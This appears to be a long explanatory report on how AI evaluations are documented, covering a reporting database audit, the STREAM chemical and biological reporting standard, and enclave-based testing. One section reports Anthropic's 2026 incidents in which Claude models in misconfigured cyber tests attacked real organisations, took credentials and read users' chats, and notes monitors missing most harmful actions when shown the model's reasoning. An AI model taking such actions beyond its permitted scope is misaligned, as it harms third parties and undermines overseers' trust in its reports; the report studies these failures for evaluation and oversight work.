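The reproducibility check finds missing settings. An ordinary test must record the temperature and the maximum answer length. An agent test must also record the test software, the test plan and the limits on the run. If any required field is empty, the site flags the triple and lists what is missing. Reuel and colleagues call these fields a minimum because they leave out the hardware and the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

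The check would not have helped with LLaMA 65B, because its two scores came from different software and different scoring rules, and the check doesn't require a record to state either for an ordinary test. Two of the three MMLU programs only compare probabilities. The model never writes an answer in those programs, so temperature doesn't apply and leaving that field empty omits nothing useful.

Completeness measures how fully a benchmark is documented. The site scores each of 28 fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit for fields that have several items, and averages the scores. A benchmark with a high score may still be a poor test.

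Provenance shows whether the developer, a third party or both together reported a score. It also shows whether anyone else has reported the same score and which risks the benchmark relates to. The site relies on what contributors say about their relationship to the developer and takes the risks from the automatically written descriptions.

Comparability looks for conflicting scores. The site flags a triple if

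(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05.

It applies this rule to scores from one party under different set-ups and to scores from different parties. LLaMA's two MMLU scores differ by 0.149, so the site would flag them. The rule uses the same threshold for every metric and ignores sampling error.

### The audit

In June 2026 the site covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues used the signals to audit the whole collection.

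| Finding | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 triples |
| Median completeness of benchmark documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party has reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 model–benchmark pairs |
| Basic fields filled in by developers | 0.0% | 180 pairs reported by both sides |
| Basic fields filled in by third parties | 16.6% | the same 180 pairs |
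| Parties' scores differ by more than the threshold | 7.2% | pairs with several parties (about 900) |
| Parties' scores differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores on the same metric |

The last two rows differ because they count different things. The 7.2% covers about 900 model–benchmark pairs with scores from several parties, and some 65 of them have a large gap on at least one metric. The 51.9% covers only the 181 groups in which several organisations reported a score on the same metric, and 94 of them show a large gap. Since there are only 181 such groups, at least 700 of the 900 pairs can't have had any scores to compare, presumably because the parties used different metrics or different parts of the benchmark. The 7.2% counts those pairs as having no gap. The 51.9% is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores conflict, although it describes a small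 and unusual set of results.

Some of the conflicts may also not be real. The paper's most striking example is a pair of scores for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from the organisation Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example does not give a size, so the two scores may well be for different models.

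Sampling error also produces false alarms. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of the 198 questions in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond correctly. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or about 4 percentage points, so the gap would exceed 5 points by chance about one time in five. In practice the risk is smaller, because models get some questions right every time and testers often average several runs. On large benchmarks, the rule misses real differences instead. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is under 0.6 points, so a 3-point gap would be strong evidence that the set-ups differed, but the site would not flag it.

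### Missing from the database or never published?

An empty field can mean that the tester never published the setting, or that nobody copied it into the database. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that Every Eval Ever does not include every published result, but they describe the gaps as a property of public reporting that would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is fair, but a platform that used more sources might find fewer gaps.

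The completeness figure is the most doubtful. A score of 10.7% equals 3 of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an automatically written description, and the median benchmark is almost certainly among those without one. For the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, completeness is 93% where the site has a description and 11% where it does not. A benchmark with a long and careful paper would score very low if the program had not yet read that paper. The median therefore mostly reflects how many descriptions the project has written, and is poor evidence of how well researchers document their benchmarks. No benchmark can currently score above 93%, because two of the 28 fields are empty for all of them.

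The reproducibility figure has a similar problem, though probably a smaller one. A leaderboard may state its temperature setting once, on a methods page, and a program that copies only the table of scores will leave that field empty in thousands of records. The share of incomplete records is already lower on the live site. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of 134,652 triples lack at least one item about the set-up. The drop is more likely to come from new data or a changed definition than from testers publishing their missing settings.

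The comparison between developers and third parties is more reliable in one respect, since both tested the same models on the same benchmarks. But a result of exactly 0.0% suggests that the site's sources for developers' scores don't include these fields, because it would be surprising if no developer had published a temperature in any of the 180 cases.

A hand search avoids this difficulty. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project despite the similar name, proposes a one-page summary of a model's test results. To try it out, the team went through the technical reports, model cards and launch posts for three models. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of them. The open model OLMo 2 had much better documentation, but its developers gave only an average over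 six safety datasets, so a reader couldn't tell whether it did badly on, say, toxicity. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the team found no specific safety tests. Three models are a small sample, but these are real gaps in what the developers published, and they support the general direction of the audit.

Their format can also hide missing information. When Dhar and colleagues didn't know how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score in the "alternative prompting" column, where it looks the same as a score whose prompting they did know. Evaluation Cards has a related fault in its simplified view for policy readers, which displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." if the reproducibility check fails. The check covers temperature and answer length, not the prompt, and the information may be on the developer's own website.

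### A table with scores from several sources

Developers' launch tables often mix scores they measured with scores they copied. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on the tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash, is unusually clear about which scores are which. By default, Google ran the Gemini models itself and took other models' scores from their developers, but there are many exceptions.

| Benchmark | Source of Gemini's score | Source of other models' scores |
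|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2 (long documents) | Google | Google |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | Google | Google for Claude Opus 4.7, otherwise each model's developer |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Google | Each model's developer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming) | Google | Public leaderboard |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | The benchmark's authors | Each model's developer |
| Finance Agent v2 (financial work) | The testing company Vals AI | Vals AI |

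One outside company measured all the Finance Agent v2 scores. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google averaged five runs using an internal version of its own agent software, and the other developers will have made their own choices. Such choices can matter more than the choice of model. Every Eval Ever contains two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Batzner and colleagues report 77.8% with the agent software Claude Code and 42.2% with another program, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent. A gap of a few points on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at programming.

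Every Eval Ever can handle such a table if the contributor creates a separate record for each source. A contributor who copied the whole table and marked Google as the source would lose the distinctions Google made between sources. The format's labels are also rather coarse. Google counts as a third party when it tests Claude Opus 4.7, as a university would, although Google sells a competing model.

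Google's note also shows a limit of the reproducibility check. Google reports using the public service with "default sampling settings" and gives no temperature. A record based on the note alone would fail the check, even though anyone with an account could use the same defaults, at least until Google changes them.

### Why there are no pass marks

Evaluation Cards gives no grades, pass marks or rankings for completeness. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers would present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when it only measures documentation. They also argue that whether a score is good enough depends on the use and the jurisdiction, which a general website cannot account for. The EvalEval Coalition's guide to the site therefore treats every published result as a claim, and the project regards an empty field as a claim nobody has made, not in itself an error.

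This is a sensible policy because the signals depend heavily on the database's coverage. Most benchmarks would currently fail a pass mark for completeness because they lack an automatically written description. Leaving out grades does not entirely prevent misuse, since the site still publishes a completeness score between 0 and 1, and anyone can sort benchmarks by it. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers use the fields as a checklist, and they accept that they can't fully prevent readers from mistaking good documentation for a good test.

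Pass marks make more sense where someone is responsible for a particular use. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes a record for AI systems in areas such as criminal justice. The team that deploys the system sets a minimum score for each aspect of quality and has to write down its reasons, so a high average can't make up for a failure on one aspect. Similarly, a format for a single kind of test, such as STREAM for chemical and biological risks, can require details that would make little sense across 635 benchmarks.

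## Chemical and biological tests in model reports, checked against the STREAM standard

Developers of the most capable models usually test whether a new model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They use the results when deciding on safeguards and release, and cite them publicly as evidence of how risky the model is. The concern has some basis in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

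Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests. Developers keep many of the questions private, partly because a question about weapons and its correct answer could help an attacker, and partly because published questions can end up in a later model's training data. They also test versions of the model that have safeguards removed and that the public can't use. An assessor therefore depends heavily on the developer's description of the test.

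### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports, a term that covers both model cards and system cards. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The three lead researchers each drafted a version from an earlier checklist, merged the drafts, and collected comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tested a near-final version on two model reports, and the team clarified the wording in response.

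| Category | Criteria | What the report must give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to; the scores that would show a capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; three items on human graders (who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed); three on an automatic grader (which model, its instructions, whether anyone checked its grades) |
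| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards in place; the prompts, tools and limits used to bring out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Three items on human test-takers (who they were, how they scored, under what conditions), or two if there were none (the reason, and another point of comparison) |
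| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreements |

At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria normally apply to a single test, because some depend on whether the graders are human or automatic and others on whether the test has a human baseline.

A report earns 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for giving a specified minimum, and 0 otherwise. Assessors score the first five categories separately for each test and the last one once for the whole report. They count only what the report itself contains, so it gets no credit for expert scores in the paper that introduced a benchmark unless it repeats them. A developer may leave out a dangerous detail without losing credit if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes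 a statement from that party.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report with less than full marks to give too little information for independent scrutiny. Even full marks would not mean that the model is safe or that the test is well designed.

One of the elicitation criteria is "Does the report specify the exact model version(s) tested?" At a minimum, the report has to state whether the tested version is the one the developer released and which safeguards were active. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of STREAM's authors work, received several variants of OpenAI's model with different safeguards. One test consists of requests for help getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of the requests. After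 SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full safeguards also refused them all. A report that gave only the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have stated a refusal rate of either 2.1% or 100% and been accurate.

Another criterion concerns the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Passing the test is much easier than advising on real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert advice, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it can.

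The interpretation category includes the question "Does the report give 'falsification' conditions for its conclusions, and state whether pre-registered?" The developer has to state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it recorded this before testing, either publicly or with a credible outside party. Without a prior record, a company could see a score of 65% and then set the danger threshold at 70%.

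### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, so they could not have followed STREAM, which appeared in August. The study covers these reports because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to compare.

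All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. For Gemini, only one made the initial assessment. The researchers sent the results to the companies for comment, and they accept that others could reasonably score some criteria differently.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. A report that combined the best parts of all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, 8 of them fully.

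The developers could therefore have learned much from each other. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Google gave confidence intervals for its scores but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

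The o3 report shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a version that had slightly different questions and required selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. OpenAI could not have known that SecureBio would recommend the harder version, which came out after the o3 report. For the test on laboratory protocols, OpenAI did explain clearly that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

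None of the three reports even partly met the other seven criteria. In particular, they gave no sample questions and no full account of elicitation, and they did not specify which results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

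Missing expert scores are a less serious gap when the benchmark is published, because anyone can look them up, as the study did. Missing settings are common in benchmark records of every kind, but they are more serious for a private test, because outsiders can't run it with different settings to see which ones reproduce the score.

### How much needs to stay secret

Reed and colleagues suggest reasons developers might have left these details out. A sample question could contain dangerous information, and publishing it could contaminate the training data of later models. A full description of elicitation might help attackers, and it could be commercially valuable.

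They argue that developers can deal with each of these problems and still publish more. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. Anthropic could publish one of its 33 questions, or 3% of the set, and stop counting it. For elicitation, an independent party could see the full details and publicly confirm that the developer followed good practice.

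This argument is convincing for most facts about method. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the margin of error or the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three reports omit that score, which is hard to justify on security grounds.

The argument is weaker for elicitation. Publishing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous, so readers would have to trust the outside party and hope it had enough time and access. Redaction also removes information readers need. STREAM's own sample answer omits about 600 words of laboratory procedure, so readers can see what kind of task it is but not whether the answer is good. Companies redact their risk reports for similar reasons. Running a private test inside an enclave is a technical way to protect the questions.

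### Rewriting a bare claim

Suppose that lab L's system card for model M contains only the sentence "The model scored below the expert baseline." A version that follows STREAM more closely might read:

> L tested version 3 of M on all 200 questions of a private virology test. The test copy had the released weights plus extra training to stop it refusing, which changed its score on an ordinary biology test by less than a point. Each question has several correct options, and an answer counts only if it includes all of them and no others. M had web search, a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer and a temperature of 1. L chose the prompt by trying twelve on separate practice questions. M averaged 52% over five runs (95% confidence interval 45–59%). The baseline comes from 16 virologists with PhDs, recruited through two professional societies and paid a bonus for accuracy. Each answered 40 randomly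 chosen questions, with 15 minutes per question and web access but no AI tools. They averaged 66% (95% confidence interval 60–72%). Before testing M, L told a government institute that it would rule out expert-level troubleshooting only if the top of M's interval was below 60%, and would otherwise apply stricter safeguards.

The new version lets a reader check its reasoning without naming any pathogen or laboratory technique. The standard error of M's score is at most √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 7 points either way. With only 50 questions, the interval would be about 14 points either way, from 38% to 66%. The same score of 52% would then not have met L's rule, but the original sentence would still have been true.

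The reader can also see that M only just met the rule, since a score of 54% on the 200 questions would have changed L's conclusion. For full marks, L would still have to add a sample question, explain which threat the test relates to, and complete the rest of the interpretation category, including a forecast of how M's performance might improve after release.

### System cards in 2026

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and related release pages, about 476,000 words in total. They found the models hard to compare because developers often choose different tests or run the same test with different tools and settings.

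Several documents from 2026 do better on points where the spring 2025 reports were weak:

- **Role of each test.** OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests it used to assess its "High" and "Critical" danger levels from those it included only for information. STREAM requires a report to identify tests that are not central to the safety assessment.
- **Answer format.** OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a virology test with multiple correct options, unlike the easier format in the o3 report.
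- **Limits of the tests.** *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which follows Meta's safety framework, states which kinds of test are private, that the set is not comprehensive, and that scores varied somewhat with the system prompt.

The GPT-6.2 card also describes where some of its new test material came from. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its account of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Readers can tell from this that the answers were probably not in the training data and that the test, which OpenAI calls exploratory, is very small.

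These examples show progress on individual criteria, but finding out whether system cards in general now follow STREAM would take another test-by-test scoring like the one from October 2025.

Independent testers have a separate standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio follows it and has published several reports separately from the developers. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes the dates of its work. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. STREAM asks developers for similar information because a team that gets results just before a launch has little time to act on them.

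SecureBio also explains that its scores on knowledge tests leave out questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, it scores 60% if refusals are left out and 36% if they count as wrong. The 60% score is a better guide to what the model knows, although it could mislead if the refused questions were unusually hard or easy. The 36% score is closer to what a user would get.

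A system card also describes a model's safeguards only as they were at launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from repeatedly running 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. A record of refusals should therefore include a date as well as a model version.

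GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. A benchmark can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model does badly on it, so even a well-reported high score doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker. An uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model, measures this more directly. But researchers may have to replace a dangerous pathogen with a harmless one, and a study that lasts days may not show what a novice could learn in months.

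STREAM gives only preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI. A working group at NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, is developing reporting practices for a wider range of tests. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes tests of a model, of a complete system, of its safeguards and of its effect on human performance, because each supports a different kind of conclusion.

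## When the test environment was not as recorded: Anthropic's 2026 evaluation incidents

A developer can fill in every field in STREAM and still describe a test wrongly, because the machines may not be set up the way the developer thinks. This happened to Anthropic in several cybersecurity tests in 2026, and the company found out only by reviewing saved transcripts.

### Four incidents in seven runs

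The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information, the "flag", from another machine. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet, and Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

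Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, had identified three incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. News outlets reported it within a day, including Axios in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and PBS in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, six were involved in the incidents. Opus 4.7 accounted for four, all against the same organisation, and Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model accounted for one each. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

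In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. One of them, from January, showed an additional incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 got into third-party systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

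The first search covered the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, so it depended on the company's own understanding of which environments were connected, which had just proved unreliable. The wider search looked for traces of access in the transcripts themselves. Outsiders could not judge the first search well either. The US congressman Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that Anthropic had not told him which period, models and types of test the search covered.

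### Declared and observed configuration

A test's declared configuration is the setup that the people running it describe in the prompt, the protocol or the system card. Its observed configuration is what the machines could do during the run. Internet access was the most serious difference between the two in these tests, but there were others.

| Declared or assumed | Observed | Records that can show the difference |
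|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Machines in the environment could reach the internet | Network logs; settings read from the running machines; a connection test |
| The target company is fictional | A real company had almost the same name and a live website | Dated domain registrations; the transcript |
| The target machine is available | In the research model's run, it shut down automatically after 24 hours | Server log and transcript, matched by timestamp |
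| The model can end the task with a command | In Opus 4.6's run, the command did not work | Error log of the test software; the transcript |

A network log is the most direct evidence for the first row. In a sealed test, the environment should contact only the service that runs the model, so one connection to any other public address contradicts the declaration. Container settings, which define what an isolated software environment may reach, are weaker evidence because they show what somebody intended, and another machine in the same environment may have different settings. The research model, for instance, reached the internet through the machines it had been set to attack. A connection test from the model's own machine alone could have missed this.

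Transcripts also contain evidence about the configuration, if they are complete. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A log of only the first 1,500 actions would have looked like an ordinary failed attempt, and a benchmark record would have recorded only the failure.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated checks on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If a reviewer reads a random share *s* of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six affected runs is

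1 − (1 − s)⁶.

This is about 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. But the open connection was presumably there in every run of the affected environments, so a proper connection test before the first run would have exposed it.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor network activity during the run. It also wants prompts to give instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies even if a setup error makes the claim false. Reuters reported on 31 August that external cyber testing had resumed after a pause of several weeks.

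In a related incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the test environment's internet access was deliberate and correctly declared, but the agents being tested took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 such actions in 10 of them. Network monitoring caught within days the kind of behaviour that had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's transcripts for months, although AISI admits that its monitoring was general and not designed to watch the test.

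### What to keep, for how long, and who keeps it

Reconstructing a run like these takes more than its score and its prompt. Somebody has to have kept:

- the test software and the settings of each machine, with the result of the connection test;
- a network log with addresses and times;
- the whole transcript, including the output of every tool and any earlier text that the software condensed during a long run;
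- the exact model snapshot, and a note of which safeguards were active;
- a register of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones.

The register would help prevent a search from missing a batch of transcripts without anyone noticing, as happened in Anthropic's first search. The snapshot lets investigators replay the run from a chosen point, which proved necessary for understanding why the models acted as they did.

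Anthropic's rules for outside testers set no retention period for logs. The January incident was discovered about seven months later, so logs deleted after 90 days would have been gone well before anyone looked. A year looks like a sensible minimum, apart from any legal requirement. There is a good case for keeping logs as long as a published risk judgement depends on them, because someone may need to check the judgement during that time.

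When a contractor runs the test, the contractor and the developer each hold some of the records. Irregular ran the machines, so it was in the best position to save their settings and network traffic, while Anthropic could search the transcripts itself. Casar asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. In its July account, Anthropic had written only that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A contract could name in advance who keeps each record and require an identifier for every run that both companies use.

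Because each developer has only its own transcripts, the contractor may also be the only one who can connect incidents at different developers. OpenAI (2026) learned from Irregular on 29 July that its models had done much the same thing, again after Irregular's fictional target turned out to share a name with a real domain.

Irregular's and Anthropic's public accounts do not fully match. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each incident. This may be because Irregular deals mainly with the shared-name case. Irregular also says the instructions gave the target's internal addresses, while Anthropic says its prompts set no limits on where to look. These statements can both be true, because giving a model an address does not forbid it to try others. The full prompts would settle the question. Irregular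 now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

Both companies have an interest in how the incidents are explained, so an outsider should be able to check that nobody has changed the logs. Depositing a hash of each log with a third party on the day of the run would be an inexpensive way to allow this. The hash would not show that the log was accurate to begin with, but running evaluations in sealed enclaves partly addresses that problem.

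### The costs of keeping logs

Storage is probably the smallest problem. If an average transcript takes up one megabyte, 481 million transcripts need about 481 terabytes, which a large AI company can afford. Reading them is harder. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and it estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a cyber test are also full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software raises alarms about intended behaviour.

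Privacy is a harder problem because a complete log contains personal data about people who had nothing to do with the test. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in one run it read users' chat histories. Deleting the personal data would protect those people but destroy part of the evidence. The transcripts are also hazardous because they record attacks that worked.

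Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Casar objected that without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. An independent group could see what the public can't, as with private biology tests, and Anthropic has made such an agreement with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and permits staff to share confidential information.

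### What the transcripts could not settle

In July, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). By its account, the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. The evidence for this was mostly the models' own written reasoning. In a letter of 10 August, 22 members of Congress asked why that reasoning was strong enough evidence, given Anthropic's own finding that models often omit what drives their behaviour (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

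Anthropic conceded the point in September and withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed. By then, it had run experiments in which researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but during the incident itself the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

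The researchers also replayed the run from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It dropped the planned route completely only when a line of output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake, but it doesn't establish that the model knew the internet was real. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant.

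A single transcript can also make a model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic said the research model's decision to stop might be a sign of progress. When researchers replayed the run from that decision, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The reasoning in a log can mislead the reviewer. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor caught the model only because it had written down that it was doing harm. Reviewers should therefore examine the actions both with and without the reasoning. Reasoning could also have misled Claude when it reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, although Claude did find the four known incidents again.

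### System cards and their corrections

All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so the results could have ended up in a system card. Anthropic did not say in its July or September account whether any published score included the affected runs. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has headings for four cyber capability benchmarks and for AISI's capability tests, but none for a test by Irregular. The runs are therefore less likely to have produced a headline result in that card, though they could have informed a broader judgement.

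If a published score did include them, the problem would extend beyond seven runs, because every run in a connected environment had conditions that differed from those declared. Internet access could have raised the score by letting the model look things up, or lowered it by drawing the model away from its target.

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its published rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures and refers to its August risk report. A reader of the older June card could easily be confused about the rating, because its summary originally said "low" by mistake. Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June.

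Later evidence also conflicts with that card's description of Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that the absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up, but accepts that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe. The 25 June version of the card predates the disclosure and contains none of this.

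Anthropic lists corrections to its cards and risk reports in a dated changelog at the front of each document. Some entries matter a good deal to an assessor. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Other entries are too vague to be much use. One in the June card lists "a minor error" in the description of a figure without identifying it. A changelog also doesn't preserve the old text, so anyone who cites a card should give the date of the version and keep a copy. Developers could help by leaving earlier versions online with their hashes.

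Anthropic also had to correct its accounts of the incidents. On 10 September it revised two details of the new assessment. The research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several, and harmful software that Mythos 5 uploaded had stayed public for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes.

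## A Gemini model tested inside encrypted hardware

Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for most of what its transcripts contained. An enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, can reduce this kind of dependence. It can also issue a signed statement identifying the software running inside it. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google and four partners had tested a proprietary Gemini model in an enclave. The aim was to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers.

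An evaluator usually tests a closed model through the developer's online service, so the developer's computers receive the questions in readable form, and they can end up in a later model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the pilot, cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions for about half of the 31 models it examined. A developer can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator can't check whether the promise is kept.

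The developer could instead hand over the weights, but few do, because weights are expensive to produce and could be dangerous if misused. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had argued that external testing must protect the privacy of both developers and evaluators, and that existing methods protect evaluators especially poorly.

### How attestation works

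Suppose a lab lets an institute test a model on secret questions, using a computer rented from a cloud company. Before uploading anything, the institute wants to know that the cloud company can't read the questions and that the computer is running the agreed software.

Encryption prevents others from reading an enclave's memory. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who physically removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

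Checking the software takes several steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the application.
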